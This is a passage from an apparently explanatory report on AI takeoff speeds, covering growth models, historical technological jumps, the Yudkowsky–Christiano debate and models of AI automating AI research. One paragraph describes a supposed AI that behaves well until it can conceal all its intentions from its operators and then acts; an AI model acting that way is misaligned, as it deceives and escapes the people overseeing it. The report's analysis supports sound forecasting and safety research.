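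On the hyperbolic curve, the economy can speed up only by getting bigger. To go from 19-year doublings to the 2.3-week doublings that Hanson forecast, it would first have to double about 16 times, becoming some 60,000 times larger. A sharp step to a new growth mode would skip the intermediate speeds, so it could bring the same pace to an economy hardly larger than today's.

### Two centuries of steady growth

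American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no clear acceleration. Erdil raised this as an objection to the hyperbolic model in the discussion under his post, asking how such a model could explain two centuries of roughly constant growth in the United States or Britain.

A commenter replied that the steadiness depends partly on the country chosen. British output per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew about twice as fast in the second century as in the first. America was catching up and settling new land for much of the nineteenth century, so it is a less suitable measure of growth at the economic frontier. The commenter conceded that a hyperbolic curve predicts a fourfold increase in the growth rate, and that the slowdown since about 1960 is a bigger problem for the model.

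Roodman argues that steady growth is the harder pattern to explain. Standard growth models produce it only because economists assume that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. In models where every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Population growth, the obvious candidate for a steady outside cause, has not been constant in the United States, where it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

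The demographic explanation accounts for both the long acceleration and its end. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break in the loop to about 1880, when families in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. After that, extra output still paid for more machines and research, but it no longer produced more people. Ideas also became harder to find, but a growing number of researchers offset this, so growth was steady.

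This explanation preserves the theory but undermines its forecast. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from an equation that assumes the loop is still intact, while Davidson's account implies that it broke more than a century ago. On that view, growth will not accelerate again by itself, but Davidson thinks it could if AI became a good enough substitute for human workers, because extra output could then buy more AI workers, which would produce more ideas.

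But a repaired loop might not continue the old curve. The curve is smooth only if s stays the same, and s depends partly on how quickly output turns into new workers. People take about twenty years to raise, whereas a company can copy software in minutes. If machines took over most work within a few years, s could rise sharply and growth could jump, even though the equation contains no steps.

### Guesswork about the ancient world

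According to Davidson, the annual growth rate of world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took some 6,400 years and the second about 500. The early figures are estimates, not measurements, so this acceleration is weaker evidence for a hyperbolic curve than it looks.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found "very little empirical support" for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The archaeological data he thought more reliable were, if anything, slightly at odds with the claim.

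AI Impacts had found roughly the proportional pattern that Garfinkel was testing, but it used De Long's series. That series takes its early population growth from Kremer, so it is not independent of Kremer's data.

Kremer and Roodman both rely on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones write that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," in a passage quoted in an Open Philanthropy post about Roodman's work. They gave about a third of the countries they covered exactly the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They defended their world total for AD 1 by saying that it fitted better on the kind of rising curve that everyone expected. Estimates made this way cannot show that growth was smooth.

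Roodman tested whether errors in the ancient data would matter. He multiplied all the early figures by factors of up to 2.7, with the largest for the oldest, and then divided them by the same factors. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But each test shifts the whole ancient series in one direction, so it can't show whether the shape of the series was invented. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane, who has criticised economists' use of the atlas, told the Long Now Foundation that "econometric analysis of guesses is not going to lead to the truth."

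Garfinkel fitted Kremer's kind of equation to the population figures up to 1700 and estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's estimate and includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly arguing against B = 1, when any value above zero makes growth accelerate and eventually reach infinity. Roodman is right, but a range that includes zero does not establish acceleration either.

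Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too uncertain to use, and illustrated the problem with a calculation. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold increase. The usual estimates give only about a fortyfold increase for that earlier period, so growth must have accelerated. But if the population in AD 1 was actually much higher, and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase. An error in the AD 1 figure could therefore remove most of the evidence for acceleration between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

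They disagreed about what to believe without the bad data. Christiano returned to the simpler theory of a single curve, arguing that three separate exponentials need more parameters and fit the better data after 1500 badly. He saw a good reason for a break at the start of farming, since farmed food could expand quickly once it exceeded foraged food, but no equally good reason for one at the start of industry.

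Garfinkel gave more weight to how different the eras were. Farming societies got almost all their energy from plants and animals, had little organised research, and could send news only as fast as a horse or a ship. He thought several such limits might have lifted within a few centuries, each helping to remove the next. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes an abrupt change less likely, unless something made them all shift together. Garfinkel offered the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain as an example. High wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and profits from the machines then funded more invention. Garfinkel claimed only that this kind of explanation was about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth.

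### Productivity that grows by addition

Better data exist for the last 130 years, and they are evidence against both models. Jones and colleagues studied *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In the notation above, growth by a constant amount each year means B = −1, compared with 0 for exponential growth and more than 0 for hyperbolic growth.

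An additive trend fitted to American productivity from 1947 to 1983 and extended to 2019 stays close to the actual figures, while an exponential trend fitted to the same years ends up far too high. Since 1947, productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level, so its annual growth rate fell from 2.5% at first to about 1% sixty years later. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

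A hyperbolic curve, which bends upwards more steeply than an exponential, would presumably have fitted the post-war figures even worse. But the study does show one abrupt change. The yearly increment was about 2% of the 1890 level until the 1930s and had reached 7% by 1950. Neither model could have predicted this from earlier data. It makes the American record look like a series of steps, but of a different kind from Hanson's, with percentage growth drifting down for decades and then jumping.

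The data up to 1960 could not distinguish between the two models, and Jones and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out growth that curves upwards only slightly. Their probabilities also depend on their assumptions about random noise.

Additive productivity growth also doesn't rule out hyperbolic output, because output depends on people and machines too. In Roodman's simulated economy, an exponent sets how the yield of research spending changes as technology improves, and a negative value means progress gets harder. He estimates the exponent at about −3 from American data since 1930. Growth in his example economy remains explosive for any value above −9, provided that population and capital grow along with output. Population no longer does, and without that part of the feedback loop, one might expect productivity growth to slow.

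### What the data can decide

The data since 1500 are good enough to count against a sudden jump in growth at the Industrial Revolution, because growth accelerated over several centuries, even in Britain. They also count against both an unbroken hyperbolic curve and Hanson's preferred fit, because growth has slowed since about 1960. The figures for earlier periods are too poor to show whether growth rose gradually or in one or two jumps.

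The long record's step-like look is also weaker evidence than it seems. Erdil's critic suggested generating ten random histories from Roodman's equation and fitting sums of exponentials to them, and guessed that the results would look about as step-like as real history. Erdil thought a fair comparison would need a better version of the step model, and sketched one with five adjustable parameters, one more than Roodman's. He said he would try some simulations when he had time.

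By the end of the exchange, Erdil had conceded that the smooth model might give better predictions overall, but he still did not trust it to predict sudden jumps. He proposed a narrower test of whether world output would grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling had taken. With B = 0.55 and no random shocks, the model never predicts growth that fast, because the next three doublings together take almost one and a half times as long as the last one. A sharp step would produce it. Erdil counted two such cases in history, while his critic counted at most one and said that it rested on guesses about ancient populations.

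## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

World history contains only two or three great accelerations, too few to show how common sudden jumps are, but individual technologies offer many more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, counts the jumps in 38 technological trends. The group wanted a starting estimate of how likely AI is to jump ahead of its own trend.

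### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, chose a measure for each, and looked for historical data. They expressed the size of a jump as the number of years of ordinary progress that arrived early:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ old yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. A jump of at least 100 years counts as large. A large jump also counts as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new value.

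The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused those 14, six of which are in the table.

| Event | Measure | Before | After | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Weight of the largest ship | one-fifth of the new record | new record | about 400 years |
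| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Time to send a short message | over a week | less than a day | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about a quarter of the new speed | 106 knots | 351 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy compared with the same mass of TNT | about 2 | about 4,500 | about 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 290 knots | about 10,000 knots | about 500 years |
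| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | about 30 K | over 90 K | 140 years |

Before 1945, the energy per kilogram of explosives had taken about a thousand years to rise from half to twice that of TNT, or one doubling every 500 years. Nuclear weapons then raised it to 4,500 times that of TNT. That is about 11 more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the earlier pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years using a more careful fit.

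The cost of an explosion did not jump in the same way. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with a share of the Manhattan Project's costs. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920, though that price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb and so understates the bomb's full cost. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online post, estimates that atomic bombing cost about as much per death as firebombing during the war and a tenth as much by 1950. By that measure, nuclear weapons brought a jump in the growth rate of cost-effectiveness, which changed little at first and then improved tenfold in about five years.

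The first transatlantic flight caused a jump in the speed record for a different reason. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best liners of 1909, but it could cover only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none of them could cross the ocean. The first one that could added all of that improvement to the record at once. The missile had a similar threshold, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. The first missile to do so was therefore bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

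### Jumps and changes of pace

Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 K a year before 1987 and by 5.7 K a year afterwards. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after, although AI Impacts did not find a robust jump in the number of books. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI ability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

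Technologies have occasionally jumped ahead of trend. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

How far the *Great Eastern* jumped ahead depends on the choice of trend. It was 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on a hyperbolic curve, which fits warships of the period better. The same problem affects any AI forecast, because a leap ahead of an exponential trend may be ordinary progress on a hyperbolic one.

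### How common jumps are

About a third of the trends AI Impacts examined had a large, robust jump at some time. That share is closer to an upper limit than an average, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had jumped ahead of trend, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. He relied mostly on encyclopaedia entries, so his judgements are much less careful than AI Impacts' measurements. His list also includes cases such as printing, where a jump may have happened but the data are too poor to confirm it.

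For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance that a technology is the kind that jumps, putting it at perhaps 30%. If AI is that kind, he gave it a 2% chance of jumping each year. He admitted that he had no principled method for this. His numbers imply a 5% to 6% chance of a jump in any given decade, though a jump in AI itself might have little effect on the economy.

### Why world output seldom jumps

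Most of the jumps were in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. Grace counts 4.6 jumps per trend for product features and 0.7 for everything else. She found none in the three measures closest to overall value, though these were also the hardest to measure. The first Atlantic cable illustrates why a jump in one feature may not produce a jump in overall value. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Since 1840, the general capacity of communications, measured as data multiplied by distance, has not jumped ahead of trend by even ten years.

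World output averages over far more activities than any of these measures does. Suppose an activity uses 1% of the world's resources and an invention makes it ten times cheaper overnight. That frees 0.9% of all resources, which is worth about three months of growth at 3.5% a year. To double output, one invention would have to affect at least half the economy. Very few inventions could, but machines that replaced most human labour would. So the fact that output has grown smoothly in the past is weaker evidence about AI than about ships or bombs.

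### Chimpanzees and humans

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* goes through eleven reasons to expect AI to be an exception. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) AI Impacts finds none of them convincing but considers the question open. The next section covers one of the eleven, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

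The most common argument for a sudden jump comes from evolution. Animal brains have been evolving for about 500 million years, but humans and chimpanzees split only about seven million years ago and still have very similar brains. Yet only humans build nuclear power stations. A small change in brain design can therefore bring an enormous gain in ability, and AI developers might stumble on a similar change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to world domination.

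Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for skill with technology, so an easy change that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they would make such a change as soon as they could, while the systems were still weak and the effect was small.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope attributes the speed of human progress to culture. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas people pass on some of what they learn. Even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survives, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Learning isn't lost in AI training the way it was in evolution, so AI developers have no equivalent gain to make.

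Yudkowsky answers that the jump in ability happened, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out good enough for nuclear physics. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a LessWrong post, reduces the disagreement to two questions. The first is whether any simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If no such change existed, the sharp transition came from how brains work, and AI may go through one too. If one did exist, the second question is whether AI developers will promptly make every simple and powerful change available to them.

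Yudkowsky and Christiano continued the comparison in a later discussion with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, published as a transcript. Christiano thinks the main difference between the two species is brain size, and notes that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds. Yudkowsky objects that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a big body can support a big brain more easily, and he concludes that our ancestors had better algorithms. Christiano replies that birds get more from each unit of energy than primates do, so evolution clearly doesn't make every improvement available to it. The answer matters because gains from size alone would be easier to forecast, and Yudkowsky accepts that intelligence would be less alarming if it worked that way. However, there is only one human species to draw evidence from.

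### New kinds of optimiser

Yudkowsky's interest in chimpanzees goes back to his older theory that new optimisation processes cause the great speed-ups. He uses "optimisation process" to mean anything that reliably finds the rare arrangements that work among the vast number that don't, as natural selection does with animals and engineers do with cars. In *Surprised by Brains*, he imagines two observers arguing about the first humans. One predicts that brains and language will begin an era of deliberate design. The other has only seen evolution take hundreds of thousands of years over each complex adaptation, and supposes that brains might be about 50% faster. Yudkowsky argues that past rates are a poor guide when the optimisation process changes.

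Hanson called this "meta-level determinism" in the title of his reply, which Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues reprint. His main objection is that growth did not speed up exceptionally when humans arrived. That is a fair test of the theory as a claim about economic growth, though it relies on the weakest of the early figures. It is a weaker test of Yudkowsky's claim about how good designs accumulate, for which nobody has comparable data.

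Hanson later argued, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, that a sudden takeover by one AI also requires powerful, undiscovered insights into how to design minds. Fast chips and editable code would not be enough, because every competing team would have them.

### A missing insight

If intelligence is fundamentally simple, a single insight might produce a large jump in AI capability. A simple technology takes only a few discoveries, so if it is also very valuable, each discovery should bring a large gain. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so intelligence would have to be unusually simple even compared with those inventions.

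Superconductors show that a discovery can make a technology jump ahead of trend. A prize-winning theory seemed to rule out superconduction above about 30 K. Then a ceramic superconducted above that limit, and the record temperature tripled within about a year. However, AI Impacts does not count the result among its very important technologies.

Nuclear weapons were important and depended on a recent discovery. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that they were already worth building by the time scientists discovered how to make them, so there was no long period of small investments and weak bombs. AI would follow that course only if nobody could have profited earlier from a weaker form of the decisive idea.

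### Spare hardware

AI might jump ahead of trend even without a new insight, because of the computers already in use. Finding a good AI design probably takes more computing power than training one system, and training takes more than running a copy. By the time developers build a human-level AI, they will therefore have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. Because software is quick to copy, the world could go from no human-level AIs to millions in a very short time.

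AI Impacts points out that a new music player can also spread to millions of machines in a day, but without much effect, because those machines already had one that was nearly as good. Copying multiplies the effect of a jump in quality but does not cause the jump. Similarly, if more hardware made AI much better, developers would already be using as much as they could afford. Both replies depend on a slightly worse system having come first, which Yudkowsky doubts.

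### Systems that are almost good enough

He doubts it because a nearly finished technology can be worth very little. A car that can handle 99% of road situations still needs a driver. If one more improvement removes the need for a driver, most of the value comes with that last step, even though the technology improved steadily.

AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. When they succeeded, bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would change far less. The early cost of nuclear weapons fits this account. People can also fill the gaps in an unfinished system, as drivers already do when they use computers to navigate. Since human skill varies from person to person and task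 to task, machines would not overtake everyone at once.

The gun argument works only if people know about the threshold and can pay to cross it early. It does not cover Yudkowsky's most worrying threshold, the point at which an AI becomes certain it can conceal all its intentions from its operators. An AI that could conceal only 95% of them would have reason to behave well until it reached that point, when it could act. A small gain in ability would then cause a large change in behaviour, and no customer would have been paying for the weaker version.

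### The 2021 argument

The economic side of the dispute rests on the principle that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) applies this principle to AI in general. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, because competitors should already have taken such an easy profit. He argued that if an AI could improve itself to world-ending strength in a day, an AI that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier.

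Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how often technologies have jumped ahead of trend. Yudkowsky said that having 95% of the ideas behind a technology rarely brings even 10% of the results. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier, and the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 more, but grows if each produces 1.001.

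Christiano accepted that new inventions can appear suddenly but said they are seldom important when they do. The Wrights' aeroplane needed years of improvement before it mattered much, and by then many companies were working on aircraft and progress was steadier. He asked for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology that had the sudden impact Yudkowsky expected from AI. Even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions in today's dollars to develop, and the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

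AI Impacts' record supports Christiano on this point, since its jumps are rare and mostly in measures that few people cared about. But it also includes the atomic bomb, and one such case is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. He argued that breakthroughs often come from places where few people are investing, as with the Wrights, who spent a tiny amount compared with all research on transport. Christiano's view requires companies to know which kind of AI research will matter and to be spending heavily on it already. He expected this to happen, with investment reaching trillions of dollars. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

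They also disagreed about what would happen to the economy beforehand. Yudkowsky forecast near-normal growth until one system was decisive, because he expected regulation and slow adoption to hold weaker AI back. In his example, scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it. Christiano and Cotra thought he was looking at the wrong industries, and that rapid growth would start in chips, data centres, solar panels and factories, where there are fewer such obstacles. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the start of Christiano's scenario.

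Cotra thought Christiano and Yudkowsky were closer on the technology than they sounded. Both could imagine AI's final rise in capability taking a couple of years. Christiano expected the time an AI would need for runaway self-improvement to fall steadily, perhaps by half each year, from a length that would make it not worth trying. Yudkowsky expected it to go from "never" to a short time once AI passed a threshold. They struggled to agree on a bet because they expected much the same events until that threshold.

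Christiano puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He also described how one could happen without any new insight or threshold. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds, he thought a fast takeoff would be very likely.

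## The first stage: AI that improves AI

In the last of Christiano's scenarios, a fast takeoff begins when people change their minds about using AI for AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying idea in 1965, arguing that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine far better than people at all such work would design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion." The process can begin well before AI reaches that level, and AI companies already use their systems to write code and run experiments for the next ones.

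Each cycle of the loop has three steps. A better AI supplies more research labour, because the same chips can run more copies of it, or because each copy thinks faster or better. That labour produces better software, which includes training methods, network designs, training data and *scaffolding* (the programs around a model that let it use tools or divide up a task). Developers then use the new software to build a better AI, which supplies even more labour.

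A loop like this does not have to accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the supply of labour grows faster than the difficulty.

### The growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

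dA/dt = δ·L^p·A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of software, measured by how much research labour AI can supply per chip. L is total research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent p is usually below 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With a constant human workforce, any b above 0 makes the growth rate of A fall as A rises.

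Now suppose that AI does all the research. The supply of labour is then the computing power C multiplied by the labour that each unit of it provides, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^p·A^(1+p−b)

If C stays constant, this is the hyperbolic equation from earlier in the report, with B equal to p − b. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

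| | p = 0.6, b = 0.4 | p = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on A | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | 15% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 2.9 years | 10 years |

A would become infinite after 3.9 years in the first case, and grow forever but at a falling rate in the second. The cases differ only in that the values of p and b are swapped, and nobody has measured either number well.

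Papers on this loop use the letter r for two quantities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), uses it for the exponent 1 + p − b. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden (2025), uses it for the ratio p/b. Both quantities equal 1 when p equals b, but elsewhere they differ. In the first case above, Ord's r is 1.2 and Davidson and Houlden's is 1.5. From here on, r means p/b.

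Researchers can estimate the ratio from past data. If labour and software have both grown at steady rates, the equation requires p times the growth rate of labour to equal b times the growth rate of software. So r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research workforce was growing, which would put r above 1.

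### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden then asked how dramatic an explosion would be. They imagined an AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 copies of itself, each as able as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. They kept the number of chips constant and simulated the loop many times, mainly varying three numbers.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
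| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour, because the extra researchers would share the same chips and duplicate some work. Estimates from five AI researchers imply a speed-up of about 10-fold, and a simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious, since weaker AI would already have found some of the easier improvements.

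Their estimate of r started at 1.4, from data on computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after training. They cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers to design for, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. After so many large corrections, a result slightly above 1 is weak evidence that r is above 1.

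Estimating the room for improvement involves even more guesswork. By one estimate, the human brain does about 10^24 calculations in 30 years of learning. If training the first AI able to automate research took 10^28, the brain would be 10,000 times more efficient. Davidson and Houlden allowed for AI to become between 10,000 and 10 billion times more efficient than the brain, partly because AI could learn from better data than any person gets.

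They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years or more. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent, to ChatGPT. These are years of overall progress at the recent pace. They assumed that half of that progress came from adding chips, so better software alone would have to deliver six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

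With every parameter at its median, the feedback adds surprisingly little to the initial eightfold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had been doubling every three months, so the initial speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11 days. Under their formula, the doubling time then falls to just under 10 days after eight doublings, before lengthening to about a month by the end of the year as software approaches its limits. Software doubles about 26 times in that year, which is a little over three years of overall progress.

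The middle case therefore looks like a jump in the growth rate followed by a few months of nearly steady growth. The jump is so sharp partly because the simulation starts on the day the new AI goes to work. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which the speed-up builds over five years. The rise in the growth rate looks much more gradual in that version, but their overall conclusions held.

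### Generation time

The growth equation has no delays, which Roodman had named as a weakness of hyperbolic models. Ord worked out what happens when each cycle of the loop takes time. He calls the length of a cycle the *generation time*, as biologists do for populations.

Suppose an AI's ability starts at 10 and squares every three months. It reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million and, after a year, 10^16. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential because the factor by which ability grows keeps rising. But as long as each round of improvement takes three months, ability never becomes infinite, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date.

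Now suppose ability rises by only 1 on each trip, but each trip takes half as long as the last. The trips take 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75 and so on, for a total of six months. Infinitely many trips fit into that time, so ability passes every finite level before the six months are over. If the times shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their sum grows without limit and ability never becomes infinite.

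The curve can therefore rise to infinity at a fixed date, a vertical asymptote, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. Even in equations without delays, he found a narrow band of cases, such as dA/dt = A log A, in which growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a fixed date. When he included delays, strong feedback normally produced this kind of growth.

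The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a model with shrinking generation times in 1985. In Ord's version, AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all of them fit into four years. But if no doubling could take less than a week, only the first seven would follow this schedule. After that, speed would double once a week for as long as improvement remained possible.

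A minimum generation time could turn a hyperbolic curve into something like Hanson's growth modes, with a short acceleration between two periods of steady exponential growth. Ord describes a similar sequence, in which progress is steady while people do the research, accelerates as AI takes over, becomes steady again at machine speed, and levels off as software nears its limits.

Measurements could show that AI progress was accelerating without showing whether growth would ever become infinite. For example, an AI could improve by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth could still remain finite. Progress could also be dangerous without continually accelerating. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

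### Three loops with different delays

AI can also improve the chips it runs on. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in computing power or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a model: about 3 months | 50% | 10^12-fold |
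| Chip design | Research at chip companies and their equipment suppliers | Adapting factories and making the new chips: many months | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Building factories: years | 80% | 10^5-fold on Earth |

They expect AI to automate AI research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies know their own research best and can generate the data needed to automate it. Chip research is more varied, depends on specialists' private knowledge and requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots. They expect the feedback loops to add to one another, and put the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two together and 90% for all three.

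By these estimates, the slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In one scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst before progress slows, and the chip loops later bring further acceleration. Observers would see two separate accelerations even though both came from AI improving AI. In another scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough, and progress picks up slowly once all three loops are running.

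Software progress could also come in steps. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect "growth spurts" because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and even making it free would only double the efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other part.

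In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also suggest that AI may bring "a series of transformative societal changes" rather than a single one, as it leads to breakthroughs in one field after another. Some of the early steps might not show up in gross world product. As Cunningham and colleagues note, AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at the work most of the economy needs.

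### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If a company suddenly had 900 times as much research labour but no more chips, much of that labour might have to wait for computing time.

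How much it would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The table assumes that both inputs matter equally at the start and that researchers never duplicate work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research from 900 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 0.5 | about twofold |
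| 0 | none |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, the explosion they model would hardly get started, so this assumption matters at least as much as the numbers they varied.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI research could accelerate without more chips. Their second model accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest AI models as those models grow. The elasticity in this model is near zero, so extra labour achieves little unless the supply of chips grows too. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and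 compare the results, but admit that this would be expensive.

Eth and Davidson, at Forethought, reply that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them. Davidson and Houlden add that companies' biggest models have grown along with their supply of chips, so the companies have made rapid progress without running more experiments at the largest scale. They also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them by only 40%.

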